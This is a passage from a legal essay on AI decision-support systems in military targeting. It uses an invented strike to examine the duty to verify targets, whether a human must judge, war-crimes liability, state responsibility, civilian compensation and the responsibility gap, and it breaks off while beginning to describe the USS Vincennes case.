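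States describe the available information in different ways. Austria refers to what was "actually available", and Canada and Britain to what was "reasonably available". Belgium refers to relevant information that was then available and that the commander could feasibly obtain. The difference probably mattered little to a commander in 1977, but it could matter a great deal to a colonel whose screen shows a score, a summary and a button that opens four hundred intercepted calls. Under Belgium's wording, an unopened file still counts if the colonel had time to open it. Nobody could read all four hundred, but a reasonable commander might read the three that raised the score most, or have an analyst do it.

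The standard could also weaken over time. If approvers everywhere come to accept machine recommendations after a glance, a court that asks what a reasonable commander does may decide that a glance is enough.

### Decisions that come before the approver

Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which an error could put a civilian on the list. The stages look like this in the invented strike:

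| Stage | Decision | How a civilian could end up as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | The commander and lawyers decide that rocket-crew members are lawful targets, and who counts as a member | The definition includes civilians, such as the mechanic on the ICRC's test |
| Choice of method | The army uses software plus an analyst rather than analysts alone | An available alternative would have made fewer errors |
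| Choice of features | Developers choose SIM changes, locations and calls, and somebody sets the threshold | Civilians show the same features |
| Classification | The software flags the man and the analyst agrees | The software malfunctions, or the analyst misses its mistake |
| Identification and location | The operator finds the man beside the pickup | The operator is looking at someone else |

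Most of the legal literature illustrates the duty with examples from the first stage, such as whether a bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues for extending it, using the example of an army that studies a factory carefully and correctly concludes that it is a lawful target, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they can't tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. If verification ended with legal qualification, that careless order would be lawful. Wolf also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. The committee said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on potential targets and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

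Article 57 poses some difficulty for Wolf because it binds people who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer who selects features a year before the war isn't planning any particular attack. The duty of constant care could cover the engineer if it is as broad as Quéguiner says. A simpler answer is that the commander who adopts the software for targeting also adopts its features and threshold, and is certainly planning attacks.

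If Wolf is right, much of the verification has already been done, well or badly, before the colonel opens the file. Wolf's first precaution at the feature stage is to measure how often the chosen features point to a civilian, because without that figure nobody can tell whether a further precaution is worthwhile. The colonel can't work it out from one man's file. An army that never measured it may have failed to do everything feasible, even if the colonel reads every page carefully.

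### What an approver may take on trust

Quéguiner accepts that commanders depend on facts gathered by others, and that the law doesn't expect them to have personal knowledge of the target. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information, and the decision-maker is responsible for wrong decisions made on reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

When a decision-maker relies on information that turns out to be unreliable, whether that was reasonable presumably depends on the grounds for trusting it. For a human informant, the grounds are usually a track record, while for software they would be results from tests on a similar population, with similar operators working at a similar pace. Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies' tests of large language models, mostly run in controlled and static settings, reveal little about how reliable the models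 are in such conditions. They want states to test the whole arrangement, including the data, screens, operators, command structure and tempo. A colonel doesn't need to understand how the software reaches 87, just as a doctor doesn't need to know how to build a blood analyzer. But a doctor can expect someone to have calibrated the analyzer, and the colonel should find out whether anyone has done the equivalent for the software.

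The colonel or the analyst can also check the individual case. Wolf distinguishes between ways they might do this, which differ a lot in what they can catch.

The quickest review is a plausibility check, in which the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the data and asks whether the target seems right. This can catch absurd results, such as a nine-year-old on the list or a phone that was in two cities at once. It is weak against the errors that matter most at the workshop, because a mechanic who repairs the crew's trucks looks plausible for the same reason the software flagged him. He visits the places and calls the people that a crew member would. Wolf suggests that the value of such a check depends on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how easy the system is to understand. Reviewers may also trust the machine too much, a tendency measured in experiments.

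A reviewer can instead check the underlying data, including whether the two transcripts were translated correctly and whether the phone locations are precise enough to rule out the bakery next door. This catches bad inputs, but Wolf doubts that a person could retrace everything that led to a classification, given the number of features and the time available, so in practice the reviewer checks only a sample. The data may also be correct and the classification still wrong. If the man really did change SIM cards twice and was near two launch sites, checking the records will confirm the score without ruling out that he is a mechanic.

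The remaining option is to add information the system lacked. An informant might know what the man does for a living, or a drone might follow him for two more days to see whether he goes near a launcher. Wolf's example is the reported practice in Gaza of checking that a person the software had flagged was male. This check would remove half of the errors if the software ignored sex and half of the civilians it flagged were women, but almost none if the software had already learned that fighters are men. As with the call transcript, the approver needs to know what information the software has already used.

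Independent checks usually have the greatest drawbacks, because they take time and lead reviewers to reject some real fighters as targets. Wolf treats them as a duty only where they are feasible. The case for them is stronger when more civilians are still on the list.

### Whether a human has to do the judging

Some lawyers doubt that the law requires a person to perform the approver's duties. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to carry it out. On this view, the law is satisfied if a machine can complete the analysis at least as well as a commander. Jensen writes about autonomous weapons, but the argument covers decision support too. Jensen also draws on state practice, arguing that the law can't already require human involvement when states discussing autonomous weapons under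 the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons hold widely different views on it.

The ICRC takes the opposite position. Jensen quotes it as saying that the rules call for "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that AI systems, including decision-support systems, must enable combatants to make those judgements. Masahiro Kurosaki, another lawyer whom Jensen cites, replies that the human-centered approach is a product of history and not a necessary part of the law. The ICRC has some support in the text, since "those who plan or decide" are people, and so are the "military commanders" in the states' declarations. But the drafters finished their work in 1977 and had no other decision-makers to write about, so their assumption that a human would decide doesn't prove that they meant to require it.

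The stronger argument against Jensen concerns proportionality. Dorsey's article *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that lawful proportionality decisions need contextual, qualitative judgement, and that relying too heavily on computational models could displace that judgement and normalize harm to civilians. It traces the habit of quantifying these decisions back to the Vietnam War, long before AI. In 2011, for example, the United States introduced a casualty cut-off, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The cut-off didn't define what was lawful, but a commander with a limit of ten may easily come to think of nine deaths as acceptable without weighing them against the military advantage expected from the strike.

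One way to test the two positions is to ask how anyone would show that a machine does the analysis well. For verification this is possible in principle. The man either belongs to the rocket crew or he doesn't, so investigators can count a system's errors and compare them with those of human analysts. Jensen's view is convincing here, because a person wrongly marked as a fighter is no better off if a human made the mistake. For proportionality, no later discovery will reveal whether two neighbors' deaths were excessive in relation to stopping one rocket crew. The best available test is whether reasonable commanders would accept the decision, and they disagree. A machine could learn to predict their average answer, but it would then be summarizing human judgements about past cases, and someone would have to decide whether the present case resembles them.

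Human judgement can also be poor. Commanders are inconsistent and tired, and they tend to overvalue their own side's military advantage. If the law requires a human to judge, it must also require conditions that make judgement possible. Otherwise, an approver could comply by signing after three minutes. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that decision-support systems often fail to provide these conditions. In Villar's view, an operator who receives a finished target profile lacks the context needed to interpret the data, so authorizing the strike isn't a legal assessment. Villar doesn't object to systems that only present information and leave people to determine who is a lawful target.

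That distinction seems too sharp. Human analysts also give commanders finished profiles, and a colonel who receives one from software can still open the footage and the transcripts. The objection is strongest when the approver receives only the profile or has time to read nothing else.

For decision support, the dispute is about an approver who adds nothing to the analysis. If the software's analysis is excellent and the colonel approves the strike without reading it, the strike can be lawful on Jensen's view, since somebody or something did the analysis. On the ICRC's and Dorsey's view, the colonel has breached the law even if the man really did fire rockets. An armed force that defends its use of AI by pointing to human approval is relying on the ICRC's and Dorsey's view, whether or not it means to, because on Jensen's view the approval isn't what makes the strike lawful.

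### When a more accurate system becomes a duty

If verification is about getting the facts right, the law might require an attacker to use AI, not just permit it. Lawyers have already debated this question for precision-guided bombs. Quéguiner concludes that no state has to buy the most precise weapons on the market, even if it can afford them, but that a state which has them must use them when practically possible. Similarly, the duty to verify doesn't require anyone to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it does require attackers to use the most effective means reasonably available.

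Quéguiner reports that most legal writers at the time rejected such a duty for weapons. One of their objections was that it would hold rich states to a higher standard than poor ones, although the law is supposed to treat all sides equally. Quéguiner answers that "feasible" already varies with what each side has, and that the purpose is to protect civilians, who are no safer because the enemy's equipment is worse. Another objection was that states would stop developing precise weapons in order to avoid the duty. This is unlikely, because armies want precision mainly for military reasons. Both answers carry over to software. Shoker and Dorsey add that technology which makes further precautions feasible can raise the standard by which others judge an attacker. They mention a Pentagon claim that an AI tool cut the time needed to validate information about civilians in an area by 97 percent during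 an exercise. If that is true, a commander with access to the tool will find it harder to plead lack of time. (They also point out that nobody has verified the claim, and that saving time isn't the same as improving accuracy.)

A duty to use the system could arise only if the force had evidence that the system and its human reviewers together make fewer errors than the alternative where the force intends to use it. Even that might not be enough. Suppose analysts working alone nominate 100 people a month, of whom 10 are civilians. With software, the same analysts nominate 1,000, of whom 40 are civilians. The error rate has fallen from 10 percent to 4 percent, but four times as many civilians are on the list. Most of Article 57 applies to each attack separately, and by that measure the software is the better precaution. But the duty of constant care applies to operations as a whole, which is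 a reason to consider the total number of civilians as well.

The case for a duty to use AI is clearest when the software can only remove targets from the list. If a system reliably recognizes that a nominated building is now a school, or that a phone has changed hands, checking every human nomination against it would spare civilians and lose only a few targets. An army that owned such a system and used it only to find more targets would have trouble explaining why these checks weren't feasible. Conversely, where the slower human method makes fewer errors, Wolf regards choosing it over AI as a possible precaution, which the law requires if it is feasible.

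### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Suppose everybody does what Article 57 requires. The army has tested the system, the analyst has checked independently, the colonel has read the file and the operator has confirmed the identification. The bomb still kills the mechanic's cousin, who never helped the armed group. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone has broken the law of armed conflict.

One view is that nobody has broken the law. The duty to verify isn't an obligation of result, and states have repeatedly declared that commanders must decide on the information they have. Quéguiner counts the victims of mistaken identification, like those of unintended side effects, among the casualties that a lawful attack may cause. On this reading, the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" concerns whom the attacker meant to attack, and an attacker who reasonably believed that the man was a fighter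 meant to attack a fighter. Wolf describes the parallel ban on attacking civilian objects as a ban on intentional attacks, which fits this view.

The other view is that the state has breached the law even though every person in the chain behaved well. The operator aimed at this man, who was a civilian. The ban on attacking civilians doesn't contain the word "feasible", which the drafters used in Article 57, and a state can generally break an international obligation without being at fault. On this view, the declarations about available information concern how to judge commanders and don't affect the state's own liability. Whether the colonel has committed a crime is a separate question that depends on what the colonel knew and intended.

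Article 57 better fits the view that a wrong identification is not a breach if the approver took proper care. If every wrong identification were a breach regardless of care, the article's wording on feasible verification would matter much less. But that view developed around individual errors that nobody could foresee, and testing a system lets an army estimate how many errors to expect across many strikes. If an army approves 1,000 strikes on people whom its process misidentifies 2 percent of the time, it should expect about 20 of those strikes to be aimed at civilians. Each of the 20 approvals may be reasonable on its own. It is less clear that the army can call the total a mistake when it knew the approximate number in advance, even if it didn't know which people would be misidentified.

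Under both views a careless mistake is a breach, so many cases will depend on whether the error was reasonable. A force that never tested its software, ignored a warning in the file or let the data go out of date can't rely on the colonel's honest belief. The attacking state holds all the evidence, which consists of test results, access logs and the version of the file that was on the colonel's screen. If the no-breach view is correct, the cousin's family has to show that some feasible precaution was missing from a process it has never seen.

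## The law on who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose the man at the workshop was the cousin who had borrowed the phone. The colonel looked at the score and some of the footage and approved the strike after three minutes. The bomb killed the cousin and two people in the house next door. Nobody had opened the four hundred intercepted calls, and in one of them the phone's owner agrees to lend it out. A private company built the software, and neither the company nor the army ever measured how often it flags civilians in towns like this one. An inquiry finds that a feasible check would have caught the mistake, so the strike was unlawful even on the view that a reasonable mistake breaks no rule.

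Several bodies of law apply to these three deaths, but how courts would apply them is partly guesswork. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) found no prosecutions for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting systems. Lawyers therefore argue from treaty texts and cases about older weapons.

### The state

State responsibility is a state's own liability for breaches of international law by its forces. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) traces the modern rules to a text that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published in 2001. A claimant must prove that someone breached an international obligation and that the conduct was the state's. The second part is easy to prove for a strike by a state's armed forces, because Article 91 of Additional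 Protocol I makes the state responsible for everything their members do. The customary rule is the same in wars against armed groups.

The claimant doesn't have to show who made the mistake or what anyone was thinking. The state can't excuse itself by showing that software made the first error, because the army chose to rely on the software. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, therefore separates state responsibility from individual responsibility and places the conceptual difficulties of military AI in individual responsibility.

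A state that breaches the law owes reparation, such as compensation, an apology or a promise to change its procedures, but the cousin's family may have no way to claim it. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation in this area of law "depersonalized" because a legal fiction treats the victim's injury as an injury to the victim's state, which then holds the claim. The family would depend on that state's government being willing to pursue it. If the town is in the army's own country, that government is the one that dropped the bomb, and the family would need a domestic or human rights court instead. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, find that civilians often receive nothing even when a state has acted unlawfully.

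States must also investigate. Just Security derives this duty from customary law and argues that a credible allegation of a serious violation is enough to trigger it. At first, an investigation may help the family more than a right to compensation, because the army holds the evidence.

### War crimes and the approver's state of mind

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against "individual civilians not taking direct part in hostilities". Article 8(2)(b)(i) covers wars between states, and Article 8(2)(e)(i) repeats the wording for wars like the one in the invented case. The cousin was a civilian and the operator aimed at him, so the colonel's guilt depends on what the colonel knew and intended.

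Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. Knowing a circumstance means being aware that it exists, and the colonel wasn't aware that the man was a civilian. Article 32 excuses a defendant for a mistake of fact if it "negates the mental element", and doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. A colonel who honestly believed the score after three minutes therefore has the same defense as one who studied the file all night, although judges might doubt that someone so careless really believed it.

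The court has read these provisions strictly. Case Matrix Network, an online commentary on international criminal law, quotes a ruling that the crime covers "first and foremost" direct intent, meaning here that the attacker aimed to hit civilians. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC declined in the Katanga case to extend liability to people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk, a state of mind lawyers call recklessness or *dolus eventualis*.

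The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) used a lower standard. It tried General Stanislav Galić for the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, under a rule in Additional Protocol I against "wilfully" attacking civilians. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. They also held that where a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The tribunal's appeal judges later confirmed in another case that recklessness is enough.

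Under the ICTY's standard, the colonel's liability depends on what the army had measured. If the army had found that only 54 percent of the software's flags were right and had told the colonel, approving the strike on the flag alone would look reckless, because it would mean accepting a 46 percent chance that the man was a civilian. A defense lawyer would reply that a reasonable person can believe something that is more likely than not, so a conviction still isn't certain. In the actual example nobody had measured anything, so the colonel wasn't aware of a specific risk and was probably only negligent, which is not a war crime under either standard. A test based on awareness therefore gives an army some reason not to measure the software's error rate.

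Error rates raise a harder problem for the general who approved the whole process. Even if only 2 percent of approved targets are civilians, a long campaign is practically certain to include attacks on some of them. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a prosecutor could argue that the general had this awareness. The argument probably fails at 2 percent, because the general doesn't know that any particular target is a civilian and the ICC requires an aim to attack civilians. Accepting it would also make nearly all commanders in long wars criminals, since no method of identification is perfect. The argument is much stronger at 46 percent, because attacks with so many errors may be indiscriminate, as Wolf argues, and the ICTY accepted that indiscriminate attacks may count as direct attacks on civilians.

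The two neighbors' deaths are a separate matter. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. The colonel had an estimate of one or two deaths and thought the bomb would stop a rocket crew, so it would be hard to prove the colonel knew the harm would be clearly excessive. The statute also lists this crime only for wars between states, so the ICC couldn't try the colonel for it in the invented war.

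### Trust in the machine as a defense

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, argues that automation bias is not an excuse by itself, but an approver's sincere belief in what the software shows can remove the mental element of the crime, even if better training would have prevented the mistake. Coco contrasts this with an operator who notices the machine's error and lets the attack go ahead anyway, which is intentional conduct for which using a machine is no defense.

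The drone operator could plead the colonel's order only in narrow circumstances. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows the plea if the operator had a legal duty to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and if the order wasn't manifestly unlawful. An order to bomb a validated target looks lawful, and the operator would usually have made the same honest mistake as the colonel.

The law is less clear about someone who merely failed to stop the strike. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for an omission seems to be limited to crimes defined by a result. The grave breach in Additional Protocol I is such a crime, because it requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute punishes directing the attack whether or not anyone dies. The chance of convicting an analyst who deliberately ignores an alert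 that the phone has changed hands may therefore depend on which definition the country's law follows. Bo expects omissions to become more important as machines take over the work and people mainly supervise.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that a military commander had effective control of the forces, knew or "should have known" that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The "should have known" standard is close to negligence. The statute sets a stricter test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Just Security, unlike the statute, applies this stricter test to commanders.

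Article 28 probably does not cover the general who let colonels approve strikes in three minutes. Under it, the general can be liable only for a subordinate's crime, and the colonel probably did not commit one, because the mistake was honest. If the colonel had noticed that the phone had been lent and ordered the strike anyway, the general could be liable for failing to foresee it.

Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues against some lawyers' suggestion that software be treated as the commander's subordinate, because command responsibility presupposes a relationship between individuals, and control over people differs from control over a weapon. A commander controls soldiers by giving orders that they could disobey, and by training and punishing them. A commander cannot control a classifier in these ways, although an engineer can correct it. According to Rethinking SLIC, a website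 on international law, a robot also has no guilty mind, so there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for.

The remaining question is whether the general is liable for their own decision to field the system. West considers a commander directly or indirectly liable if a war crime results from the commander's failure to understand the system, authorize its use lawfully or deal properly with its malfunctions. The requirement of a war crime is hard to meet, because fielding untested software is careless but is not a war crime at the ICC unless someone also intended to attack civilians.

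### Dereliction of duty

Military law can punish carelessness without a war crimes charge. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offense. According to Just Security, a prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused intended to hit a civilian. If the colonel served in the American forces, dereliction of duty would be the most realistic charge.

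The prosecutor would first need to identify the duty. The colonel clearly broke the unit's procedures if they required the approver to review the intercepts that contributed most to a score, but complied if they required only that an officer of sufficient rank confirm the target. The prosecutor could fall back on the general duty to verify targets, but the defense would point out that everybody in the unit worked this way. Vague rules for approvers therefore make dereliction hard to prove, which protects both the approvers and the people who wrote the rules.

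Dereliction also carries much lighter penalties than a war crime, and it applies to uniformed personnel, so a civilian engineer at the software company normally couldn't be charged with it. The armed force prosecutes its own members and controls the evidence. A conviction would establish that the colonel neglected a duty but wouldn't by itself compensate the family.

### Claims by the family

Civil claims require less proof than criminal charges, but courts often refuse to hear them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits against the United States government, but it excludes claims arising out of combatant activities in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. *Collateral Damages*, a study of American and Israeli compensation for civilians, quotes a 2004 judgment by a court in Haifa over a boy's death. The court called the death a terrible tragedy but held that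 it "does not justify imposing liability on the State and on the soldiers".

Governments sometimes pay without accepting liability. *Collateral Damages* reproduces an American payment voucher from Afghanistan in 2005 that lists $2,500 for the death of a wife. The main American compensation scheme for foreign civilians has a "combat exclusion", as *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* calls it, which is a serious obstacle for the family of someone killed in a strike. A discretionary payment might arrive sooner than a court award, but the state decides whether to pay and how much, and nobody has to find out what went wrong.

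### Developers and contractors

The engineers who built the classifier could in theory be guilty of aiding a war crime. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, an aider must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, whereas the ICTY accepted knowledge that the help would assist it. Both rules require that there be a crime, so the colonel's honest mistake is again an obstacle to conviction. The ICC tries only individuals, so it can't try the company.

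A malicious engineer is easier to convict, because Article 25 also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one. An engineer who deliberately labeled civilians as fighters, knowing that officers would order strikes on them, could be guilty even if every officer acted in good faith, though careless labeling would not be enough.

The company's contract might promise a certain level of accuracy or testing, and the army could sue if the company broke that promise. The family normally couldn't sue under the contract because they aren't a party to it. A contract can also shift the cost of a civil judgment to the public. Since 1958, American law has allowed the government to agree to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks.

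If the family sued the company in an American court, the company would probably argue that it had only done what the military wanted. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that defense in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. An American soldier had sued a contractor over a suicide bombing by one of its employees at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found that the contractor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. A lower court threw the case out because it concerned combat. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that such a suit can go ahead when the military neither ordered nor authorized the contractor's conduct.

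The judgment also reviews an older rule on defective equipment, from a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch. A manufacturer has a defense if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers it knew of. The defense generally doesn't apply if the product was a stock model or the specifications didn't mention the feature that caused the harm.

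This defense would affect possible claims over the targeting software in different ways:

- The army chose a low threshold after the company had warned that 70 percent of flags would then be wrong. The company has a strong defense, because the threshold was the military's decision.
- The army asked for software that finds rocket crews and left the training data to the company, which used data from a different population. This resembles the Court's example of an air conditioner whose buyer specifies the cooling capacity but not the safety features, so the defense would probably fail.
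- The company sold the army a standard commercial product with a bug that merged two people's phone records. The defense would probably fail here too.

Even then, the family would have to prove that the defect caused the deaths, and the company would reply that a colonel reviewed the recommendation and decided to attack. Under *Hencely*, a suit that challenges the military's own decision is the most likely to fail. The company therefore benefits legally if the human approval is real, or at least looks real. *Hencely* also involved an American soldier injured by a security failure, so the judgment doesn't settle what would happen if foreign civilians sued over a strike. The dissenting judges warned that such trials would draw juries into military decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider how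 they price risk.

The following table applies each body of law to the invented case.

| Who | What someone must prove | Remedy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state, under international law | A breach, by its own forces | Reparation, usually owed to another state | Liable, but the family may have no court |
| The colonel, for a war crime at the ICC | Intent to attack a civilian, with knowledge | Prison; the court can also order reparations | Not guilty if the belief was honest |
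| The colonel, under the ICTY's standard | At least recklessness | Prison | Probably not guilty, because nobody had measured the risk |
| The general, under command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the general knew or should have known about | Prison | Not guilty, because there is no underlying crime |
| The colonel, for dereliction under US military law | A duty that the colonel knew or should have known about, and neglected | Court-martial | Possibly guilty, depending on the unit's rules |
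| The state, in its own courts | Fault, and that no combat exception applies | Damages | Claim probably barred, with a discretionary payment possible |
| The engineers, for aiding a war crime | A crime, plus purpose or knowledge | Prison | Not guilty |
| The company, in a civil suit | A defect that caused the deaths and that the military didn't direct | Damages | Uncertain, and difficult to prove |

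### The responsibility gap

Most of the individuals in the table escape liability because nobody had the required state of mind. Lawyers and philosophers call this the responsibility gap. The argument began with autonomous weapons, but Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, also applies it to a human who relies on an algorithm. The software that marks the cousin as a fighter can't form an intention, and the colonel intends only to attack a fighter. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, accepts this result for autonomous weapons and thinks nobody should be criminally liable for a violation that no human committed intentionally or recklessly.

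Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, replies that the gap isn't new, because a soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian car for a tank commits no war crime either. In his view, machines are a concern only if they widen the gap, and they would narrow it if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Bo answers that nobody can make this comparison, because there are no good statistics on how often humans misidentify targets. Human and software errors are also hard to separate, because people label the data and the software then shapes what other people believe. As with precautions, it also matters whether one counts errors per strike or in total. Software that is more accurate but proposes many more targets can increase the number of families who lose someone in a strike for which nobody is guilty.

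West calls concern about an accountability gap overblown, because commanders and states remain answerable whatever weapon they use. Among cases without human fault, West distinguishes unforeseeable hardware failures ("malfunctions") from unforeseeable software failures ("errors"). But the software that flagged the cousin may have worked as its designers intended. Anyone who knows a classifier's error rate and the size of the population can foresee roughly how many civilians it will flag. Somebody chose the threshold for flagging people, and that decision can be examined even though it was made long before the strike and was not about any particular person.

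There is therefore a gap in responsibility for war crimes, at least at the ICC, but the state is still liable, and a commander who fielded untested software may have neglected a duty. Both answers are legally convincing but less reassuring in practice, because they depend on the attacking state to pay its victims voluntarily and to prosecute its own officers for minor offenses.

### Who bears the blame inside the chain

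One worry is that the approver will take the blame for the system's errors. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher whom Bo cites, studied aviation accidents and found that investigators and the public went on blaming the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) similarly argues that in targeting, someone without the time or information to contest a confident recommendation becomes a rubber stamp, yet remains legally responsible for results they couldn't realistically predict or prevent.

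The opposite worry is that an officer's approval of a strike shields everyone who designed the process from blame. The company can call the strike a military decision, the general can cite the approval as a safeguard, and the government can say that a human was in control. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens without AI. Targeting staff feel that the commander pushed them towards a low casualty estimate, while the commander trusted their information, so after civilians die "everyone can persuade themselves, and others, that they are not to blame".

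Both can happen after the same strike. An army could discipline the colonel and announce that it has dealt with the problem, while the threshold stays where it was. Criminal law makes the crumple zone less likely than the analogy with pilots suggests, because the colonel's honest belief is a good defense to the most serious charge. The danger is greater in disciplinary proceedings, where negligence is enough and the colonel's name is on the form. (The evidence from aviation also concerns accidents that the public demanded to have explained. Armed forces investigate many strikes in secret, which makes it easier for nobody to take the blame.)

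A fair allocation of blame would depend on where the error was and who could have seen it. The colonel deserves blame for the error over the lent phone if the software listed that call among the three that mattered most. If the call was number 312 of 400 and looked like the others, most of the fault lies with whoever decided that three minutes and a score were enough for an approval. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier choices in the system made inevitable. Because the approval record looks the same in both cases, an investigator also needs to know what was on the screen, how much time the colonel had, and how many other names were waiting.

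### State liability without fault

Crootof's proposed remedy is to make states pay. In 2016, *War torts* defined war torts as serious violations of the law of armed conflict that give rise to state responsibility, whether or not any individual is guilty. A second article with the same title, *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), starts from the broader problem that no one is liable for lawful, unintended harm. It proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts.

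Under the 2016 version, the cousin's family would still have to prove a serious violation, using records that the army holds. Under the 2022 version, they would need to show only that the army's bomb killed him. The neighbors' families could claim too, even if the strike had been proportionate. It wouldn't matter whether the error came from the software, the colonel or the drone operator.

Liability without fault could also improve targeting, if the payments were large enough. Suppose an independent check on every target would cost an army $1 million a year and prevent 10 civilian deaths. At $2,500 per death, the check would save $25,000 in compensation, so an army that considered only money would skip it. The check would pay for itself only if compensation reached $100,000 per death.

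Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that near-strict liability is likely to disrupt the existing balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. A wealthy state might treat compensation as the price of an attack and take fewer precautions, while poorer states and armed groups might be unable to pay. Compensation might also replace any finding of wrongdoing, although Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside war crimes, as civil and criminal law do within a country.

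States would have to agree to this, and the powerful ones would expect to pay the most. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, observes that states regularly set up one-off claims bodies, such as the proposed commission for Ukraine, but that these help specific, politically popular groups. As a more modest first step, a state could promise compensation for every person its forces misidentify, without waiting for a treaty.

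### Duties on designers and commanders

Other proposals would define more precisely what people must do before a strike. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, wants recurring legal reviews signed by legal, technical and operational authorities, adversarial testing before deployment, and logs that link each stage of a system's life to identifiable people. A Small Wars Journal article proposes asking whether the operator can explain the recommendation, has enough time for a legal assessment, and is free to reject it. West wants commanders to know how well a system distinguishes fighters from civilians, how often its data are updated, and how it treats ambiguous targets.

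Duties like these would make the existing offenses easier to apply. If a regulation required a named officer to measure the error rate in each new area, failing to do so would be a specific neglect of duty, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to argue about what a careful general does. Whoever chose the threshold would then be responsible, as well as whoever approved the strike. Civilian developers would need equivalent duties in contracts or ordinary legislation, because military law doesn't normally apply to them.

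The main risk is that the duties are met only on paper. An army could collect four signatures on a review that nobody read, and those signatures would protect the people who signed, just as the colonel's approval now protects the colonel. A requirement to report a number, such as the share of flags in this town that turned out to be wrong, is harder to meet without doing the review.

### Criminalizing recklessness

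Bo expects the mental element for war crimes to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk. States could adopt the ICTY's standard in their own law or amend the Rome Statute, though an amendment to its list of crimes binds only the members that accept it. The case for either change is strong where someone knew about a serious risk and ignored it. For example, an officer who has read that 46 percent of flags are wrong and still approves strikes on flags alone has done something much worse than make a mistake.

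But this would close less of the gap than it seems to. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarizes an earlier article by Bo, which found that in most cases where humans work with machines, even a lower standard such as *dolus eventualis* might not be met. The machine changes what people notice, and someone who doesn't notice a risk can't consciously accept it, so the colonel who didn't know the error rate would still be acquitted.

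Recklessness works better as a crime when an army must also calculate its error rate and report it to the people who approve strikes, because they can then no longer plead ignorance of it. The same report would go to the general who set the threshold, who would have known of the risk for longer than any of the colonels approving strikes. Without that duty, prosecutors would mostly be limited to charging officers in units that had chosen to test their software.

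## Inquiries and court judgments on earlier mistaken strikes

Bo found no war crimes prosecutions over AI-enabled targeting, so the closest evidence comes from older strikes. Official inquiries or courts examined eight incidents between 1988 and 2021 in which people approved strikes or fired based on wrong information. Three involved automated displays, and most did not involve machine learning.

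The eight cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often approvers are wrong. The public heard about them because the dead were airline passengers, allied pilots, people in an embassy or patients of an international charity, or because relatives and journalists kept asking questions. The cases can still show how several trained people miss a factual error, and what happens to those people afterward.

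### Automated displays

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that gathers radar and other sensor data and displays it to the crew. The plane, an Airbus, was climbing along its usual route to Dubai, but Captain Will Rogers believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward his ship.

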